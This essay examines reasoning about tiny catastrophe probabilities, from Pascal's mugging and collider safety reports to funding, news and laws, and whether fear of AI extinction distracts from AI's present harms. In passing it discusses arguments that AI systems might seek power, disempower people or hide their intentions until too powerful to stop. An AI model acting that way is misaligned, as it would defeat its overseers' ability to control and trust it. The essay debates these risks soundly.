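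Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's dialogue and adds a stranger difficulty. In his simplest case, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other half a 10⁻²⁰ chance, but Pascal can't tell them apart and guesses at random. The average chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger asks for Pascal's guess and promises just enough to make the offer look worth 1.5 happy days. If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the offer is worth only 0.75 days, so he should keep his wallet. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to promise ten thousand times as much, and the offer is worth about 7,500 days. Pascal should therefore plan to turn down muggers who seem relatively honest and pay the ones who seem most dishonest.

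In Russell's models, allowing for mistakes lowers the value of some offers and raises the value of others. Where the value falls, it falls only by a finite factor, so an offer that promises enough is still worth taking. Karnofsky avoids this result only by assuming that the error grows with the promise and that extreme values are almost impossible to begin with.

Russell finds a reason to be wary of honest estimates. Suppose a project's true chance of success is 10⁻¹⁵ and people are equally likely to guess ten times too low, exactly right or ten times too high. Their average guess is 3.7 times the true figure, so someone comparing speculative projects should usually scale such estimates down.

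Karnofsky admits that he can't derive his prior from a formula, because nobody knows which past actions to compare a new one with. He relies on intuition instead, and acknowledges that this can be an excuse for believing what one wants. A person who dislikes talk of AI risk can choose a prior so low and so certain that no argument could change it.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

The same adjustment can raise an estimate. If a rough calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, mistakes in it have almost no room to make the true figure lower and plenty to make it higher. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows for scientific safety reports. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the report's argument is sound. The report estimates only P(X|A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. The overall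 probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the reported risk of a disaster is one in a billion, the argument behind that figure has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million, so the real risk is about a thousand times the reported figure.

One chance in 1,000 of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill.

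Physicists faced this problem during the Second World War. According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023), Edward Teller had suggested by 1942 that the heat of an atomic bomb might fuse hydrogen in the air and water into helium, releasing enough energy to sustain the reaction until it consumed the atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the view that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take that chance.

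A fire of this kind spreads only if the burning air gains energy faster than it loses it. Three Manhattan Project scientists summarised the calculations in a report in 1946, the year after the first bomb test. They concluded that however hot the air became, it would lose more energy as radiation than the reactions could supply. Reaching the necessary temperature would also take far larger bombs than anyone was then considering. Even with such bombs, electrons would further cool the air by passing their energy to light. The physicist Hans Bethe recalled in a 1991 interview, quoted on Physics Forums by the user undefined314, that the work had shown the disaster to be "incredibly impossible".

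"Impossible" here means that P(X|A) is zero, which leaves only the second half of the formula. With the same invented figures as before, one chance in 1,000 of a flaw and one in 1,000 of disaster if there was one, the risk from the test would have been one in a million. The world had about 2.3 billion people, so the expected loss would have been about 2,300 lives. The physicists may have had good reason to use much smaller numbers, but they couldn't have got them from their calculation of the energy balance.

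A serious mistake did occur in the same field in 1954. Designers at Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had not accounted for how one form of lithium would react. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers understood the physics well and had every reason to be careful. A safety argument can still hold despite an error that large if its margin is large enough, so the size of the margin matters more than a confident statement that disaster is impossible.

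Physicists have since given even smaller figures for particle colliders. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure that their argument contains no mistake. An earlier study of a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion a year, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the argument had a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, more than a million times the risk it calculated.

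That collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a real gap in the argument that it was safe. The argument relied on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth or the Moon. But however common such disasters were, people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The researchers corrected for this and still got a very low risk. The same problem limits what anyone can infer from the fact that the atmosphere has never caught fire.

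The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. The black-hole study argued first that such black holes would quickly evaporate, second that if they didn't, they would keep an electric charge that would make similar natural ones noticeable, and third that if both claims were wrong, natural black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each had a one in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But arguments by the same people often share assumptions.

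Critics complain that by this reasoning nobody could safely drop a pencil, since no proof that it is harmless can be certain. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible way for the pencil to destroy the world, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. A harder problem is that nobody knows P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If the argument has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, a critic can get almost any answer between the report's own figure and one in 1,000 by choosing a value for P(X|not A), and could easily choose one that suits a conclusion they had already reached.

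The formula can change a reassuring estimate by a much larger factor than an alarming one. Suppose a listener thinks an argument about AI has an even chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 1 per cent without it. If the risk calculated in the argument is 5 per cent, the listener should say 3 per cent. If it is one in a million, the listener should say 0.5 per cent, which is 5,000 times the calculated figure. The same listener should also lower a near-certain risk of doom, from 99 per cent to 50 per cent.

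### Who has to prove what

A listener still has to decide how plausible the conclusion is without the argument, and who bears the burden of proof. Thorstad thinks that people who warn of existential risks bear it and have not met it. He argues that several of their claims, including that AI poses a significant near-term threat that people can reduce, are implausible to begin with and lack the evidence to overcome this. He also objects to what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which someone whose strong claim lacks support falls back on saying that it must have at least some real chance of being true, since even a small chance is enough for their argument when the stakes are this high.

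Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) applies this standard to one part of the case about AI. Many of the arguments assume that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad had earlier pointed out that power would help a toddler or a toad get what it wants, but that this doesn't mean either will try to overthrow humanity. He finds that none of the leading defences of the idea supports a version strong enough to show that AI systems would disempower people. A reader who agreed might, for example, lower Carlsmith's fourth premise from 65 to 10 per cent, which would reduce the final figure from 5.1 to 0.8 per cent. But Thorstad himself says that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction this century should be deeply frightening. He and his opponents disagree about whether the evidence supports a risk that high.

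Estimates can also gain authority through repetition. In *The Precipice*, Ord gives personal estimates of several existential risks and asks readers to treat them only as a guide to the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* warns that people could still become too attached to the numbers. If ten experts reached an estimate independently and each opinion had a likelihood ratio of 2, together they would multiply the odds by 1,024. If nine had taken the number from the first, the ten together would only double the odds. A reader who sees the same figure in ten articles can't easily tell whether the estimates were independent.

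Thorstad also criticises what people infer from high estimates. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he finds across a range of models that pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. Suppose humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction in every century. If it survives this century, it can expect to last five centuries, counting this one. Removing all of this century's risk therefore gains 20 per cent of five centuries, or one century. If the risk is only 1 per cent per century, survivors can expect 100 centuries, and removing this century's risk gains 1 per cent of 100, which is also one century. Making this century completely safe gains no more when the risk is high, and each percentage point of reduction gains much less. The main way to avoid this conclusion is to suppose that the danger is high now but will later fall to almost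 nothing, which he thinks also lacks evidence.

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad argues that correcting three common mistakes greatly lowers the value of reducing existential risks. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that the value remains vast. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people, then lowering the risk by one part in 10²⁰ would still create 10²⁸ lives on average. This repeats the mugger's calculation, and Karnofsky would give very little weight to a product of such rough guesses.

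Precautionary reasoning starts from the consequences of being wrong. *Big Bang, Low Bar* takes its name from the principle that when a possible disaster is very large, people should need less evidence before they take a warning seriously. Its main example is the space shuttle Challenger. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers warned that it might not be safe to launch in cold weather, but NASA managers dismissed the warning, and the shuttle broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The engineers couldn't prove that the launch would fail, but they didn't need to, because a delay would have done much less harm than a crash.

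The engineers had seen damage on earlier flights, but nobody has examined a superintelligence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* treats this as a difference of degree, since people who manage risks often have to rely on imprecise and disputed expert judgments, and doing nothing is also a choice. But the principle doesn't remove the need for evidence about the precaution, because delaying AI could also do great harm, for example by delaying cures for diseases.

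Whether to wait for proof depends largely on whether it would arrive in time. Suppose a danger has a 5 per cent chance of being real. If it is real, it will cost 1,000 units, and precautions costing 10 units would have an even chance of preventing it.

| What people do | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Take precautions now | 0.05 × 500 − 10 = 15 |
| Wait, and a clear warning always comes in time | 0.05 × (500 − 10) = 24.5 |
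| Wait, and a warning comes in time in one case in five | 0.2 × 24.5 = 4.9 |

With these figures, waiting is better only if a real danger would give a clear and timely warning more than about 61 per cent of the time. Two people could agree on the 5 per cent and still disagree about what to do if one expects AI to cause small disasters first and the other expects it to behave well until it is too powerful to stop.

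### Checks on mistakes and checks on wishes

All these methods need numbers that nobody can measure, so a person who wants a particular answer can usually find numbers that give it. Ord and colleagues see this danger in safety studies, where a project's supporters and opponents hope for opposite conclusions about its safety.

Stating every assumption guards mainly against error. Readers can see which of Carlsmith's six figures to dispute, and notice if two of them conflict. But someone who wants the risk to be 1 per cent, or 40, can list six assumptions that produce that figure and sincerely believe them all. The list helps other people find the bias more than it helps the author. Asking someone else to repeat the calculation has a similar limit. It would have saved the spacecraft that NASA lost at Mars in 1999 because one program produced figures in imperial units and another treated them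 as metric, but it won't expose an assumption that appeals to both teams.

Predictions that could fail early give better protection against motivated reasoning, because nobody's hopes affect the result. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a theory of rare disasters also predicts the right number of smaller, more common ones. Carlsmith's argument can be tested this way, because he expects a good number of warning shots before AI systems do damage on the scale of a trillion dollars. But people have to say in advance what would count against their view. Otherwise a worried person can explain years without warning shots by saying that the systems are hiding their intentions, and a sceptic can dismiss every warning as an ordinary bug.

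A hostile reviewer's wish to find a flaw can offset an author's wish to be right. Ord and colleagues recommend a "blue" team that tries to assess a risk objectively and a "red" team that tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other. When the argument under review is that AI will cause a catastrophe, the red team should instead try to show that it won't. Reviewers must want to find a flaw and have enough time to look for one, and the author's friends may not. Carlsmith admits that the people he talks to most about AI are mainly friends and colleagues who were already worried, and that this probably distorts his judgment in ways he can't fully correct. A red team can also fool itself, so someone has to check its objections.

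The most direct way to address motivated reasoning is to scrutinise reassuring claims as closely as alarming ones. This applies Kunda's question of how one would have judged the opposite result. A sceptic who lists everything that must go wrong for AI to kill everyone should also list everything that must go right for people to keep control. Someone who suspects hidden flaws in a collider's safety report should look just as hard for them in a calculation that predicts disaster. Equal scrutiny won't reveal a mistake that both sides share, such as a wrong idea of what future AI systems will be like.

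Kaufman wanted cryonics to work, so he also decided, before building his model, how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up. His estimate fell below that threshold, and he didn't sign up. Setting the threshold first kept him from adjusting it to fit the estimate, though he could still have raised the probabilities of individual steps without realising it.

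## Whether worry about future catastrophe crowds out present problems

Trying to prevent a catastrophe, like signing up for cryonics, costs money that could be spent on something else. Many critics of AI fears care less about whether they are justified than about what they take away from people who are suffering now.

### The charge of distraction

Cegłowski ended his 2016 talk by complaining that worry about future catastrophe distracts people from present problems. In Idle Words he quotes a line, which he credits to John Rich, that many people will die of cholera if everybody contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains. For Cegłowski, the neglected problem was the machine-learning systems that companies already ran. He feared that people would use them to exploit others, or would carelessly build immoral behaviour into them. He said the technology industry had created a powerful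 system of social control based on surveillance, and that the people running it were "distracted by a crazy idea". He compared them to atomic scientists who worried so much about setting fire to the atmosphere that they forgot they were making nuclear weapons.

He also thought the idea made surveillance worse. Since AI learned from data, anyone trying to build superintelligence had a reason to collect as much data as possible, including from microphones in people's homes. That harm could occur even if the idea distracted nobody from present problems.

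The charge that worry about future AI catastrophe crowds out present problems became common in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it. Within days, Timnit Gebru and three other critics of the AI industry replied on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute. Their statement, DAIR (2023), objected that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing: companies exploiting workers and taking huge amounts of other people's data, synthetic media spreading prejudice and polluting public information, and a few people gaining power at everyone else's expense. They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" hid who was responsible by drawing attention to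 the machine instead of its builders. They wanted laws to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do, and they wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers and immigrants facing automated border controls, to have a say.

The letter addressed some present problems. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* quotes its questions about propaganda and job losses. The article agrees that misinformation, effects on work and safety are all risks, but argues that the letter misrepresents them.

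In June the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price criticises their editorial. He quotes them comparing the doomsday talk to a magician's sleight of hand, and claiming that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

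These critics combine two claims. One is that attention is limited, so a politician thinking about extinction has less time for biased algorithms. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) argues that doomsday talk makes misinformation and breaches of privacy look trivial. Such warnings could have this effect even if everyone who gave them were sincere.

The other claim is that distraction benefits companies. An article in Scientific American accuses corporate AI laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to turn regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. The claim is true only if companies encourage the fear and gain from it.

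Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find little support for the second claim. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear does, since it attracted investors and alarmed people. Industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has an interest in the answer. But the paper also cites Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, who said that AI's current problems deserve our full attention. This complicates the charge because it suggests that a company can also find it convenient to call the fear a distraction.

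### What would count as crowding out

Suppose that groups working on AI's present harms receive $20 million a year, and groups working on extinction risk receive $10 million. After a wave of alarming headlines, funding for the present-harms groups rises to $30 million and funding for the extinction groups rises to $60 million. The present-harms groups' share has fallen from two thirds to one third, although their funding has grown by half. Whether the headlines crowded out funding for present harms depends on what donors would have given without them. If donors would have given the present-harms groups $40 million, the headlines cost those groups $10 million, but if donors would have given $25 million, the headlines brought in an extra $5 million.

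The money for preventing extinction might also have come from a cause unrelated to AI. Gebru and her colleagues wanted people to attend to the present harms of AI, while Cegłowski also complained that his rich industry did nothing for poor people in California. A donor who switches from malaria nets to AI safety supports Cegłowski's complaint but takes no money from work on the harms that concerned Gebru.

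Crowding out could affect what the public worries about, what journalists cover, where money and staff go, and which laws governments pass. Evidence about one of these may not apply to the others. For example, people might read about extinction and remain just as worried about deepfakes, while the only official responsible for AI spends a week on a speech about superintelligence instead of working on deepfakes.

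### Public concern

Some psychologists think people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new fear leaves less room for old ones. Others expect worry to spread from one danger to another. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes mixed evidence.

Researchers used the pandemic to test both ideas. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents considered climate change a bigger threat than the virus. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites other research in which worry about the climate and attention to climate news fell during the pandemic.

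Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea directly on AI. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about its immediate dangers to society, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep them consistent.

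In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans to rate how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. They then realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be. In May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons how likely each outcome was within ten years and, separately, how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

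The table shows how reading about existential risk changed people's average ratings, in points on the scale.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
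| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If fear of extinction distracted people from immediate harm, the figures in the last three rows should be negative. Five of the six are positive. Hoes and Gilardi made many comparisons, so they adjusted for the chance that some would look significant by luck. After this adjustment, the only increases that remained statistically significant were the two in the first row and February's increase for immediate harm. May's fall in the impact rating narrowly missed significance.

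We would expect that fall if the complaint is right that worry about future catastrophe makes present harms look trifling. People who have just read about extinction may think that losing a job is as likely as before but matters less. The fall did not recur in June, when more people took part and each rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. June's result has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a fall of up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is still possible. June's sample was also entirely American, whereas half of May's was British.

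In June, people thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely. They rated the possible impact of the two about equally.

The experiments give good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people much less concerned about present harms. They can't show the effect of years of books, podcasts and conversations with worried friends. Rating scales also let people give every danger the top score, whereas a foundation with one grant left has to choose a recipient. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the result leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce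 alertness to present ones.

Messages about extinction may be too unpopular to distract many people from present problems. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to move people to act, and those about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. They suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced. In June 2025, they also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

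Trippenbach and his colleagues work in campaigning and advocacy and worry about catastrophic risks themselves, so they had no obvious reason to want to find that such warnings work badly. But they were looking for messages that mobilise people, and a message can take up someone's attention without leading them to act.

Public indifference might even make it easier for the idea of future catastrophe to distract officials from present problems. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions largely determine policy. A few worried advisers could then have a large effect.

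### News coverage and internet searches

Journalists have written much more about AI's effects on society than about extinction. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos studied English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). They used a language model to find 47,731 descriptions of negative effects in 16,312 articles. Societal risks made up about half of the coverage and existential risks about 7 per cent. Of the six categories, only environmental risks received less. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that misinformation alone received about a fifth of the coverage of AI risks in both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets in the United States.

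These shares suggest that doomsday stories haven't taken over the news. But they cover nearly three years, so extinction could still have dominated for a few weeks, perhaps while a government was deciding what to do. A front-page story can also matter more than ten short reports inside the paper. Allaham and colleagues couldn't retrieve about three quarters of the articles they had selected, many because of paywalls. A better test would compare coverage of present harms in weeks with and without major news about extinction, controlling for new products, which can prompt both kinds of story.

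Internet searches show a similar pattern. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis that found interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased. Its author works in AI governance and leaned towards those worried about extinction, as did much of the intended audience. When a statistical model separated interest in extinction from interest in AI generally, the effect of interest in extinction on searches for most topics was too small to distinguish from zero. Interest in extinction was associated with slightly fewer searches about copyright but slightly more about the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Something the model left out, such as a lawsuit or a new product, could have caused either result.

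### Money and researchers' time

Early grants show no sign that groups working on AI's present harms lost money when fear of extinction spread. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million for three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 for five years. It gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million for two years, up from $1 million for three. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, but did not say over how many years.

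Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so decisions made in 2023 are early evidence of any change. We also don't know what these groups would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. The alarm may even have helped them by persuading donors that AI was important. Most importantly, we can't tell from a few grants how total funding is divided between the two kinds of work, or whether charities outside AI have lost donors.

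People can care about both future catastrophe and present problems more easily than they can find time to work on both. A computer scientist who spends a year testing whether a model hides its goals can't spend the same year checking whether a hospital's software treats black patients worse. But her choice takes a researcher away from the study of bias only if she would otherwise have worked on that, rather than on something like advertising.

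Students may be the most likely to face a choice between working on future catastrophes and working on present problems. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price mentions a July 2023 Washington Post article about how Stanford and other elite universities had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". The article quoted critics who said that believers obsess over one kind of catastrophe and neglect many others. Researchers could test this by asking applicants for AI safety jobs what else they had applied for, and tracking what the unsuccessful ones went on to do.

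### Legislation

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues point out that this is the opposite of what we would expect if preoccupation with extinction led politicians to neglect current abuses. Newsom said the vetoed bill could burden the state's AI companies and overlooked smaller, specialised models, which might be just as disruptive. In 2025 he signed a different law on catastrophic risk, along with one on chatbots that act as companions.

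Other governments have also dealt with both kinds of harm. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as threats to national security. The European Union's 2024 AI Act bans some present uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring, and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

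The critics' best example is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023, which concentrated on extreme dangers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally discuss global threats, just as climate summits discuss global warming more than local air pollution. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show what ministers and officials would otherwise have done with their time. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords has since warned that exaggerated fears for humanity's survival must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material and disinformation. A Lords committee nevertheless accepted that catastrophic risks couldn't be ruled out.

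*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 US federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026. It used a language model to classify the risks and parts of the economy that each document covered, and compared the coverage with 272 experts' ratings of how vulnerable each part was.

The documents often covered the security and reliability of AI systems, but rarely environmental harm or the loss of value in human work. Finance and healthcare received less attention than their vulnerability would suggest, while national security received a lot. Some present problems therefore get little attention, but so do dangers from many AI systems interacting, which are among the newer and more speculative risks. Security and the government's own use of AI may compete more for officials' time than superintelligence does.

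Most documents that mentioned a risk discussed it in no more than a few sentences. Hung and colleagues included bills that never became law and left out general laws that may also apply to AI, such as those against discrimination. Their figures therefore measure what officials and legislators wrote about, not how well the law protects people.

Some critics are still convinced that influential plans for governing AI hide harms that researchers have already documented. Others have changed their minds, including Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote AI Snake Oil's criticism of the pause letter. He later said he had been wrong that worry about future catastrophe distracts from present harms. He had considered the effect on campaigners and policy as well as on public opinion, and came to think that people working on AI safety and on AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they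 were generally unwilling to work together.

### Shared remedies and early work

Present and future harms may share some causes. A company rushing to beat its rivals may release a hiring program without checking it for bias, and later release a far more powerful system without checking whether people can control it. A law requiring independent tests before release could help in both cases.

Brauner and Chan, who take extinction seriously, make this argument in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* takes the opposite view of superintelligence but reaches a similar conclusion, that working on present concerns can also counter longer-term dangers. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adds that AI need not be superintelligent to contribute to a catastrophe, because today's systems could make existing dangers worse. Even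 the pause letter and its critics agreed on some remedies. Gebru and her colleagues supported the letter's call for ways to identify synthetic media, which they had proposed two years earlier.

But many remedies help with only one kind of harm. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing prejudiced or abusive material from training data, which may make a system fairer without making it less likely to seek power. Tests for hidden goals don't help a worker whom a faulty program has dismissed. A government that has money for only one of these remedies must choose which harm to address, even if its citizens are equally worried about both.

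Price accepts that money and time are limited, and he thinks this is a reason to plan for both kinds of risk together, so that specialists don't waste effort by working separately. Joint planning could prevent two teams from building the same test, but it can't increase either team's budget, and it also takes time.

He also argues for starting early, because present decisions can restrict later ones. Once banks, hospitals and government offices depend on a particular kind of AI, replacing it may be slow and expensive. Whether other preparations should start now depends on how long they will take and when the danger might arrive. If a safeguard needs ten years of research and the danger is 15 years away, people can wait five years at most, but if the danger is 400 years away, they can leave the research to descendants who will understand the machines better. The sceptical and concerned forecasters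 of 2023 gave typical dates for AI displacing humans that were about four centuries apart. They would therefore disagree about the value of early work even if they agreed that AI will eventually be dangerous.

### When present problems crowd out preparation

People harmed by present problems can vote, sue and talk to journalists, but people who might die in a catastrophe in 2060 can't complain about it yet. Swoboda and colleagues think that elections and the wish to protect a brand keep politicians and companies interested in current problems. In February 2024, for example, Google suspended image generation in Gemini after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. A catastrophe that hasn't happened gives companies no similar embarrassment to correct.

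The small share of news about existential risk and Newsom's 2024 veto both fit the idea that present concerns crowd out preparation for future catastrophe. But journalists and politicians may find extinction implausible, and would then give it little attention even without competing concerns. Hoes and Gilardi designed their main test to find out whether fear of extinction reduces concern about present harms, so it doesn't settle whether concern about present harms reduces attention to extinction.

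Trippenbach and colleagues hope to avoid the conflict by using familiar concerns, such as jobs and children's safety, to build public demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. The plan could fail if politicians respond only to the familiar concerns. For example, a campaign about children and chatbots may produce a good law on that subject but leave legislators feeling that they have dealt with AI.

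### What a worry costs and whether it is true

Even perfect evidence that worry about AI catastrophe crowds out present problems would not show that AI is safe. Suppose a town has bad drains and an old dam that might burst. Each engineer who repairs drains for a year prevents two deaths from cholera. Inspecting the dam would take five engineers off the drains for a year, so ten more people would die of cholera. If the dam burst, it would kill 10,000 people.

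If the inspection were certain to find and fix any fault, it would be worth doing as long as the chance of a burst was above:

10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1 per cent

If the inspection had only a one in ten chance of preventing a burst, the figure would rise to 1 per cent. The ten cholera deaths are real either way, but they aren't evidence about the state of the dam. People who call the inspection a distraction assume that the dam is probably sound, that the inspection wouldn't work, or that they owe more to people who are already ill.

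Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a billion will regard almost any effort to prevent it as a waste, while someone who puts it at 10 per cent may think that some money should move from present problems to prevention. Measuring budgets more accurately won't resolve their disagreement.

Competition for money also gives people another motive for scepticism, since someone who has spent a career on present problems has a reason to hope that the risk of a future catastrophe is small.
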